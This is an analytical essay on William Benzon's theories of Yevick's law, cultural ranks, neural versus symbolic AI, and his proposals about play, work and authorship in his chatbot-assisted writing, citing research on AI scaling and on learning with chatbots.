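In *Principles and development of natural intelligence*, Benzon and Hays (1988) proposed five principles by which brains process information. They took the fourth, the figural principle, from Yevick. In a passage that Benzon (2020) reprints on his blog, they draw "Yevick's law" as two curves, which show how complex a symbolic and a holistic representation must each be to identify an object. For a square, the symbolic description can be simple, while the holistic one has to be complex. The reverse is true for a face, and a precise enough symbolic description would be more complex than the face itself.

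The figural principle is about objects that fall in the middle, with no simple representation of either kind. According to Benzon and Hays, the brain recognizes small parts as wholes, connects them symbolically, and checks the result against an overall view. For example, someone looking for a friend's house might recognize a red door and a crooked chimney on sight, remember that the door is to the left of the chimney, and check both against the look of the street.

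In a 1987 paper they had used the same idea to explain metaphor, the mechanism of Rank 1. When someone calls Achilles a lion, the concept "lion" works as a filter on the concept "Achilles" and brings out the fighting fury the two share. Grammar keeps the two terms in place while this happens.

Applying Yevick's argument to thought goes well beyond shapes on transparencies. In *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, a working paper from January 2025, Benzon notes that Yevick herself had generalized from vision to thought, as he and Hays did later. The extension is still an analogy because, as far as Benzon knows, the mathematics for it "has yet to be done".

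Some of the brain science is also out of date. Benzon asked ChatGPT for a third-party assessment of the 1988 paper and published the result in *Natural intelligence Revisited* (2026). ChatGPT wrote that many of the claims about mechanisms "have aged poorly", especially those about brain anatomy and the stages of evolution, but it described the interaction between holistic and symbolic processing as still relevant.

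The 2025 working paper is mostly a dialogue with Claude 3.5, but Benzon says its definition of intelligence is in his own words. He defines intelligence as the capacity to assign work to symbolic processes, holographic processes or both, as the problem requires. The usual definition is roughly the ability to learn and use a range of strategies to solve problems, which Benzon thinks is probably correct but gives researchers little to work with. He considers his own definition speculative, but thinks it names specific mechanisms.

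A researcher could test a system against his definition by giving it a mixture of problems and seeing whether it chooses a suitable method for each. The hard part is knowing what a problem requires, and the definition doesn't cover how a system would find out. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches through possible moves symbolically and uses a neural network to judge the positions. But its designers decided which method to use for each task, so by Benzon's definition much of the intelligence was theirs.

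### The argument of April 2026

In *Ramble* (April 7, 2026), Benzon wrote that Yevick's paper is Rank 5 because "it takes two different computational regimes as objects of thought" and relates them to different environments. The post looks back on two months of work with chatbots, and Benzon doesn't say whether he or a chatbot first gave this reason. A week later he developed the idea with Claude in the New Savanna dialogue on arithmetic and language. That dialogue doesn't label the speakers, but the replies usually make it clear who is writing.

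Benzon begins by comparing two kinds of memory. A digital computer finds each item in its memory by its address, while the brain seems to find memories by their content, as a hologram does. A large language model imitates the brain's kind of memory on a digital computer. Benzon then turns to Yevick and says that the world we live in makes both kinds of processing necessary: "Not contingently necessary, but logically so."

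Claude argues that a world with scientists in it must contain things that people can break down into separate symbols, or there would be no language or arithmetic. It must also contain things like faces and organisms, which a list of parts fails to capture. Claude concludes that any mind able to deal with the whole world needs both kinds of processing.

Benzon then suggests that "Yevick's proof is Rank 5", and Claude makes most of the argument for this. At each rank, the previous rank's methods become objects of thought. Claude says that Gödel and Turing each examined a single formal system, but Yevick examined the relation between two kinds of computing from outside both. The mechanism of Rank 5 might be proofs about what any adequate mind must contain. Claude also considers the objection that comparing two models is ordinary Rank 4 work, and answers that Yevick went further by proving that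 the world requires both.

The case depends on that answer, and Yevick's words do not support it. Her abstract describes a tentative model, and her 1978 rule is about which method identifies an object "most readily". A less convenient method can still work. For example, the scores in the table above are a holographic match computed with step-by-step arithmetic, and digital computers do the same on a large scale. If a proof of necessity is what separates Rank 5 from Rank 4, the paper belongs to Rank 4.

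Benzon's reason in *Ramble* doesn't need such a proof, but earlier work had already met the standard it sets. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied simple neural networks that combine many small observations of a figure at once. They proved that these networks cannot in general tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each observation covers only a limited part of it. A step-by-step procedure can do this. Minsky and Papert had therefore made two kinds of computing into objects of thought, and related them to visual patterns, six years before Yevick. Either their book was also Rank 5, or doing this is not enough to define a new rank.

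Benzon has a better argument in Hays's 1981 idea of a rule for choosing among methods. Yevick's law is such a rule, for deciding when to describe an object and when to match it. But engineers often choose a method to suit a problem, and that doesn't count as a new stage of culture. To mark such a stage, the rule would have to be much more general, and many people would have to learn it.

This is why the lack of a named medium for Rank 5 in the dialogue matters. Claude replies that a rank just beginning would not have one yet, and adds that the difficulty of imagining Rank 5 from within Rank 4 "is exactly what the theory predicts". As with ChatGPT's similar remark about saturation, the opposite would have fit the theory equally well.

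A single paper could at most be a case of a new rank emerging, and few people have read this one. Benzon says he has looked for references to Yevick in current AI research since at least the release of GPT-3 and has found none. He thinks her work got lost because she published it when symbolic AI was at its height and neural networks were at an early stage. He also says that he and Hays may have overvalued it.

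Claude's agreement again adds little independent support. In the 2025 dialogue, an earlier version of Claude had discussed Yevick at length before Benzon realized that it didn't have the full text of her paper. He uploaded the paper, and Claude concluded that the main discussion still held up. In June 2026 Benzon talked about Yevick with Google's AI and asked Claude for a summary, which he published in *From Jagged AI to Scaling, Yevick, Natural Intelligence, and Beyond* (2026). Claude called the conversation "a kind of vindication narrative".

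### Neural networks, symbols and the models of 2026

AI researchers disagree about whether neural networks are enough for human-level intelligence. According to Benzon, most believe that larger networks and more data will be enough. Gary Marcus, Subbarao Kambhampati and others argue that AI also needs symbolic mechanisms, such as explicit rules and logic. Benzon agrees with them and uses Yevick to argue that each method suits a different kind of object. In the April dialogue he calls the debate "still born" and points out that developers are already giving language models a primitive external memory.

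*Dense Holographic Associative Memories* (2026) shows that holographic hardware can perform the exact computation that a modern Hopfield network, a neural network that works as an associative memory, uses to retrieve a stored pattern. A volume about a centimeter across could hold around a trillion connections. The paper predicts that such a memory would be only one component of a vision system.

The way people now use language models also fits Benzon's view. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, much as a pupil writes out a long multiplication. Models also use calculators, run programs and send proofs to Lean for checking. Claude describes these additions as rediscoveries, "under engineering pressure", of what Yevick proved. Chess may be another example, since players must keep exact track of the position. In July 2026, a blogger on a York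 University site described language models as barely at novice level on a test called ChessBench (jonathan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a symbolic search, plays better than any human.

But chain of thought is not good evidence that AI needs separate symbolic machinery. The same neural network writes the steps and reads them back, so all it needs is somewhere to write. Yevick could be right that there are two ways of identifying objects even if one kind of network can learn both. Claude calls the additions workarounds but also compares them to the human invention of writing. In the theory of ranks, writing made Rank 2 possible, so it would be odd to treat the same step in AI as only a workaround.

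Claude is also inconsistent about what a language model is. It first describes the model as a sequential system imitating a holographic one, and uses this to explain the model's trouble with spatial reasoning and with recognizing what is new. Later it describes the model as an associative system that lacks sequential precision, and uses this to explain why the model needs a calculator. Each description makes some sense, because the network runs on an ordinary digital computer, but together they allow a failure of either kind to confirm the theory.

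Later evidence counts against what Claude and Google's AI said about the limits of scaling. Claude said that the trouble with space and novelty was not among the "engineering failures to be fixed by scaling", and its summary of the 2025 dialogue called for fundamental changes in architecture. Google's AI told Benzon in June 2026 that scaling was hitting a wall because training data was running short and returns were diminishing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (November 2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's records and calculated that the models' errors in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

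ARC-AGI-3 tests abilities close to those Claude had in mind. It consists of small games on a colored grid, and players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the test came out, the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every game and that leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. Both are still large language models, so whatever held the earlier ones back was not a permanent limit of such models.

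GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. This result could lend some support to Benzon's theory if the adapted setup helped by giving the model a better way to keep notes or run programs. Researchers could test this by running the same model on the same games with and without those aids.

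## What Benzon expects AI to do to work, play and authorship

Benzon also expects AI to change everyday life, and his main worry is what people will do when they no longer have jobs. Since early 2025 he has been working on a book about this, first called *Welcome to the Fourth Arena*, then *Homo Ludens Rising*, and now *Play: How to Stay Human in the AI Revolution*.

The book contrasts Homo economicus, or economic man, who organizes life around work and gain, with Homo ludens, or playing man, who organizes it around play. The second name comes from a 1938 book by the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, who argued that law, poetry and even war grew out of play. He defined play as free activity, set apart from ordinary life, with its own rules and no material profit. *Trapped in work-mode @3QD* (2025) quotes Huizinga's complaint that in the nineteenth century "work and production became the ideal,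 and then the idol, of the age". Benzon takes from him the idea that a life centered on work is fairly recent, so people could live differently.

Benzon uses "play" more loosely than Huizinga did. In the comments on his *Chapter Outline* (2025), he tells a reader that by "ludic" he means something more like "exploratory". That meaning lets him count basic research as play, including the work of Bell Labs and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. It also makes his proposal more attractive, because a life of exploration sounds fuller than a life of games. But it blurs the contrast with work, since a salaried physicist who follows her curiosity is both working and playing.

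### Why a basic income might not prevent despair

Benzon accepts in the outline that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, might keep people alive after AI takes their jobs, but he expects them to despair anyway. He says our institutions are "shrink-wrapped" around Homo economicus, so people get their sense of meaning from their jobs and lose it when they lose those jobs.

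Benzon's main example is his father, a talented man with many interests who spent an enormous amount of time playing solitaire after he retired. Benzon also points to the rise of retirement coaches, who help people adjust to having their time back. He suggests that a basic income for people who haven't made that adjustment would indirectly subsidize the drug industry. Solitaire is an awkward example for a defender of play because it counts as play under Huizinga's definition. Benzon therefore needs to define play more broadly, as exploration.

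Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb examined a similar question in *Changing Identity* (2014), using a long-running German survey. Unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. This supports Benzon's view that much of the misery of unemployment comes from what society expects of people. But people who retired from a job were on average about as satisfied afterwards as before, so Benzon's father may not be typical. The results also suggest that a basic income might work better than Benzon fears if people came to see it as they see a pension.

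So far there is little sign that chatbots have given workers more time to play. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, and most of them spent it on other tasks at work. This fits Benzon's claim that people and institutions turn spare time back into work. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if many people lost their jobs.

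### Kisangani and the digital doppelgangers

Benzon presents his alternative as a story in the working paper *Kisangani 2150* (2025), which starts from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *New York 2140*. In the novel, the sea has risen 50 feet and much of New York is under water. After a financial crisis modeled on that of 2008, the government takes over the banks and passes new taxes, which pay for public goods.

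Near the end of the novel, the characters dance to West African pop in a club below the waterline. Benzon makes this club an outpost of the Mystic Jewels, a secret society of musicians and artists whose founders include Duke Ellington and the novelist Octavia Butler. By the mid-twenty-first century the society is centered in Kisangani, a city in the Congo Basin. The rest of the world lives under the "Hegemony" of Homo economicus, is modestly prosperous, and still uses today's kind of AI. The Jewels build a different technology, hide behind stealth equipment that Benzon borrows from Marvel's films, and reveal themselves in 2150. The Hegemony's institutions then give way to a new order in which people are free to play.

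Benzon presents the digital doppelgangers as more than a plot device, but only as "one possibility". Each child would get an AI companion at about the age when children learn to walk. The companion would have a robot body, and a ceremony would mark each move to a new body as the child grew. It would stay with the person for life and learn their needs and interests. When the person died, the companion might fade away, reorganize itself into something different, or go to work in space.

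Doppelgangers would also share what they had learned with one another, and later children would grow up among them. Benzon thinks the doppelgangers would always depend on human DNA for variety, which fits poorly with his view that minds can change through culture alone. New human lives might well give the machines new ideas, but most of the novelty would come from experience and culture rather than DNA.

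The story of the Jewels is clearly fiction, and Benzon's call to organize institutions around play is a proposal. His forecasts are less clear. He says it is "quite possible" that many people will lose their jobs to AI and find few new ones. But the working paper's abstract says that AI offers a choice between work and play, then says that play "will become the defining characteristic of human value". If people have a choice, they could also choose work or fail to agree.

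They might also lack the power to choose. People can devote themselves to play only if they have food and housing. If AI does most of the work, its owners will receive most of the income unless governments redistribute it. Robinson's novel addresses this problem by having the government take over the banks after a mass refusal to pay rents and mortgages. Benzon mentions the takeover and the taxes, but his own story relies on a secret society with superior technology.

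A chatbot raised part of this problem in *On the need for a society that honors Homo Ludens* (2025), a dialogue with either ChatGPT or Claude (Benzon doesn't remember which). It said that office workers might gain flexibility while service and manual workers lost jobs with nothing comparable to replace them. Benzon responded only to the last paragraph of its reply, which was about the need for new narratives about a meaningful life. Such narratives might persuade voters to support redistribution, but he doesn't argue this or otherwise explain how people would get the income they need.

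A reader of the outline raised a related objection by quoting the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who thinks most people cannot find real meaning without "meaningful objectives that go beyond games". Benzon replied that this would have to wait until he had finished the book. His broader definition of play partly answers the objection, because it includes exploration, which can have serious aims. But if AI also becomes better than people at science, human exploration may no longer be needed, which would make it more like a game.

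### The Fourth Arena and the four ranks

Benzon divides the history of the universe into Arenas. The first is matter, which began about 14 billion years ago, the second is life, and the third is human culture. He expects a Fourth Arena to arise as humans and AI develop together. In the outline he says meaning will then become "a constitutive principle in the universe". He doesn't explain what this would involve, and he admits in the working paper that he is "still a bit mystified".

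All four ranks fall within the Third Arena, so the Fourth Arena would be a much larger change than a fifth rank. One chapter of the outline covers the ranks. It traces the path from speech to the computer and ends with humanity "on the brink" of the Fourth Arena, without mentioning a fifth rank. The chapter is meant to show that culture has already changed in kind several times, which makes another such change easier to believe. But the mechanisms of the ranks do not imply that people will value play more than work.

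Benzon's idea that expressive culture, such as music and storytelling, changes before practical culture could connect his expectations for work, play and authorship. If he is right, a new rank might begin in play. But the theory's best-developed case, the adoption of Arabic numerals in Europe, suggests that practical culture can change first. Fibonacci filled his book on the numerals with problems about prices, exchange and profit, and merchants were among the first Europeans to use the new arithmetic.

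Benzon also argues that AI research needs play. He says companies are spending heavily on one technology while exploratory research declines, and compares them to a whaling crew that knows its ship perfectly but has never seen the Pacific or a whale. A reader commented that this needed support. The comparison is less convincing now because large language models have kept improving. A different kind of AI could still turn out to be better, and companies under pressure to earn profits might be slow to look for it.

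Benzon's view of when we cross the threshold has also shifted. In *Homo Ludens Rising*, a post from May 2025, he asks how anyone could describe something truly new with existing concepts. He answers that we may already have crossed the threshold, and says he is convinced that we have. In the outline, two weeks later, he put humanity back on the brink, "trapped on the threshold" unless someone invents new technology. The idea that we have already crossed gives Benzon a way to write the book, but he offers no evidence for it.

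### Fourth-rank technology in second-rank institutions

ChatGPT makes a different kind of forecast in the February 2026 New Savanna post that distinguishes emergence from saturation, which it wrote from a discussion with Benzon. It writes that Rank 4 technologies, including AI and computer networks, are "being pulled toward Rank-2 institutional forms", meaning charisma, faction and personal loyalty, and that they put pressure on Rank 3 habits of self-control. For example, a social network might use advanced statistical models mainly to find followers for one politician, and make those followers too angry to think before they act.

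This is a plausible description of some current politics, but the post doesn't explain why charisma and faction belong to Rank 2, which Benzon and Hays identified with writing and definition. ChatGPT's reasoning seems to be that Rank 3 separates a person from an office, so loyalty to a person must be older. Faction fits this less well. The post treats the US Constitution as a Rank 3 document, and James Madison, one of the Constitution's main designers, thought the causes of faction lay in human nature and wanted a system that would work in spite of them. Charismatic leaders also used radio very effectively before digital computers existed.

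It is unclear how far Benzon shares the warning. He says in his first line that ChatGPT wrote the post, but the text then refers to "David Hays and I", as if Benzon were speaking. In his own writing from 2025, he makes a related complaint, that institutions made for an earlier economy are capturing a new technology, but he blames the demand for growth and quarterly profits and doesn't mention charisma or faction. The two problems also need different remedies, since a society could stop organizing life around work and still be full of charismatic leaders. The Mystic Jewels, with their secrecy and famous founders, look rather like a faction themselves.

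### Benzon's own work with chatbots

Benzon's conversations with chatbots are a small example of the change he is trying to describe. In *Ramble* (April 2026), he says Claude and ChatGPT worked out some implications of his ideas "more rapidly than I could have done" and took them in unexpected directions. Almost none of this was on his agenda for the first quarter of the year.

One example is Benzon's work on Coleridge. He had made a table for the poem "This Lime-Tree Bower My Prison" showing how the people in it correspond to parts of a hypothetical mechanism of emotional attachment, and how those correspondences change between sections. ChatGPT suggested how to make a similar table for "Kubla Khan". If that works, Benzon could compare how two very different poems move through the same mental territory. He says he will find out whether it does "in a year or three".

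The chatbots therefore changed what Benzon worked on and how fast, but the post lists more starting points than finished results. It also describes a skill that chatbots could not easily pick up, which is drawing diagrams of semantic networks. Hays taught Benzon to draw them, and Benzon thinks an AI would have to learn in a similar way, by trying to draw them and having someone correct its attempts, because reading articles that use such diagrams is not enough.

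In June 2026 Benzon asked who deserves the credit for this kind of work. *Creating Imaginary Bank Notes with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how he had ChatGPT design currency for Kisangani, in units called Riffs. For the 20-Riff note he asked for a futuristic look, the made-up word "Jivometric", a djembe drum and a cowbell, but gave almost no other direction. He says he lacks the skill to make such images himself. He asks a similar question about his long written dialogues, where the chatbot writes most of the words. "Still, I feel that it's my conversation," he writes, because he decides where it starts and which points to explore further.

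Benzon compares himself to a film director, who is responsible for a film although other people write, act and build the sets. ChatGPT called this "a very good analogy" and credited him with "field authorship", meaning that he had created the imaginary world that gave the notes their character. It proposed separate credits for having the idea, building the world, directing, making the image and choosing the result. This list is useful because it allows credit for the engravers and designers whose work the model learned from. Benzon makes a similar point about science, citing the paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson, which, as he recalls, had more than a thousand authors.

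But a film director makes hundreds of decisions, and Benzon says he did nothing to guide these images after the first prompts. He was closer to a client who commissions an engraver and likes the first proof. He has a stronger claim to authorship of the world of Kisangani, which ChatGPT could draw on because he had put his documents in the same project. Benzon expected, in line with ChatGPT's reply, that the same prompt in a separate chat would give the note a different "vibe", but the post does not show that he tried it. He could make ten notes each way and ask readers to sort them. If they couldn't, there would be little reason to attribute the notes' look to the background documents.

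### Recirculating culture or changing how people think

Benzon says his discussion of the banknotes bears on the idea of AI as a cultural technology. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out this view in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that people should think of large models as similar to writing, print and markets, which let people use what many others have learned, rather than as intelligent agents.

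Gopnik, a psychologist who studies children, has also argued that such models are better at imitating than at innovating. In an experiment she published with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023, people and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler goes with a compass in most texts but doesn't help draw a circle, while a teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models chose it less often. Models have improved greatly since then, and Claude's result on prime numbers seems to contain a new idea, so they can do more than repeat what people have written.

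Even if AI models only recirculated culture, that would not settle whether they bring about a new rank. Writing and print are both cultural technologies, but writing became the medium of Rank 2, while print, in Benzon's view, gave people no new tools for thinking. His theory therefore implies that we should ask whether people who use AI learn to think in a way they could not before.

In the banknotes post, Benzon offers a thought experiment in which every letter in a model's training text becomes a colored dot. People could no longer read the text, but the dots would relate to one another as the letters did, and he says a model needs only those relationships. The argument is about what a model learns, and he doesn't say in the post what its users learn. He came closest to answering that in April, when he remarked that the chatbots had helped him think coherently about Rank 5, though this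 is one person's impression.

One reason to doubt that users learn much is what psychologists call "cognitive offloading", which Fortune (2026) describes as using a tool to reduce the mental effort of a task. It says that generative AI takes over the reasoning through which people build expertise. The worry goes back to Socrates, who feared that writing would weaken memory. But offloading can also help people think. Someone doing long multiplication writes down the intermediate results, which frees attention for the next step, but still has to know the method.

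In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In four mathematics sessions, some students practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and the rest with only their books and notes. All then took an exam without help. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users did 17 percent worse on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and made almost no difference to exam scores.

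Many students had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the students who got them still learned no more than those with books. A new rank would require people to gain an ability, as schoolchildren do when they learn to multiply on paper. The experiment covered only four sessions with a 2023 model, and its students were beginners. Benzon brought decades of his own work to his conversations, so he was better placed to judge the answers and build on them.
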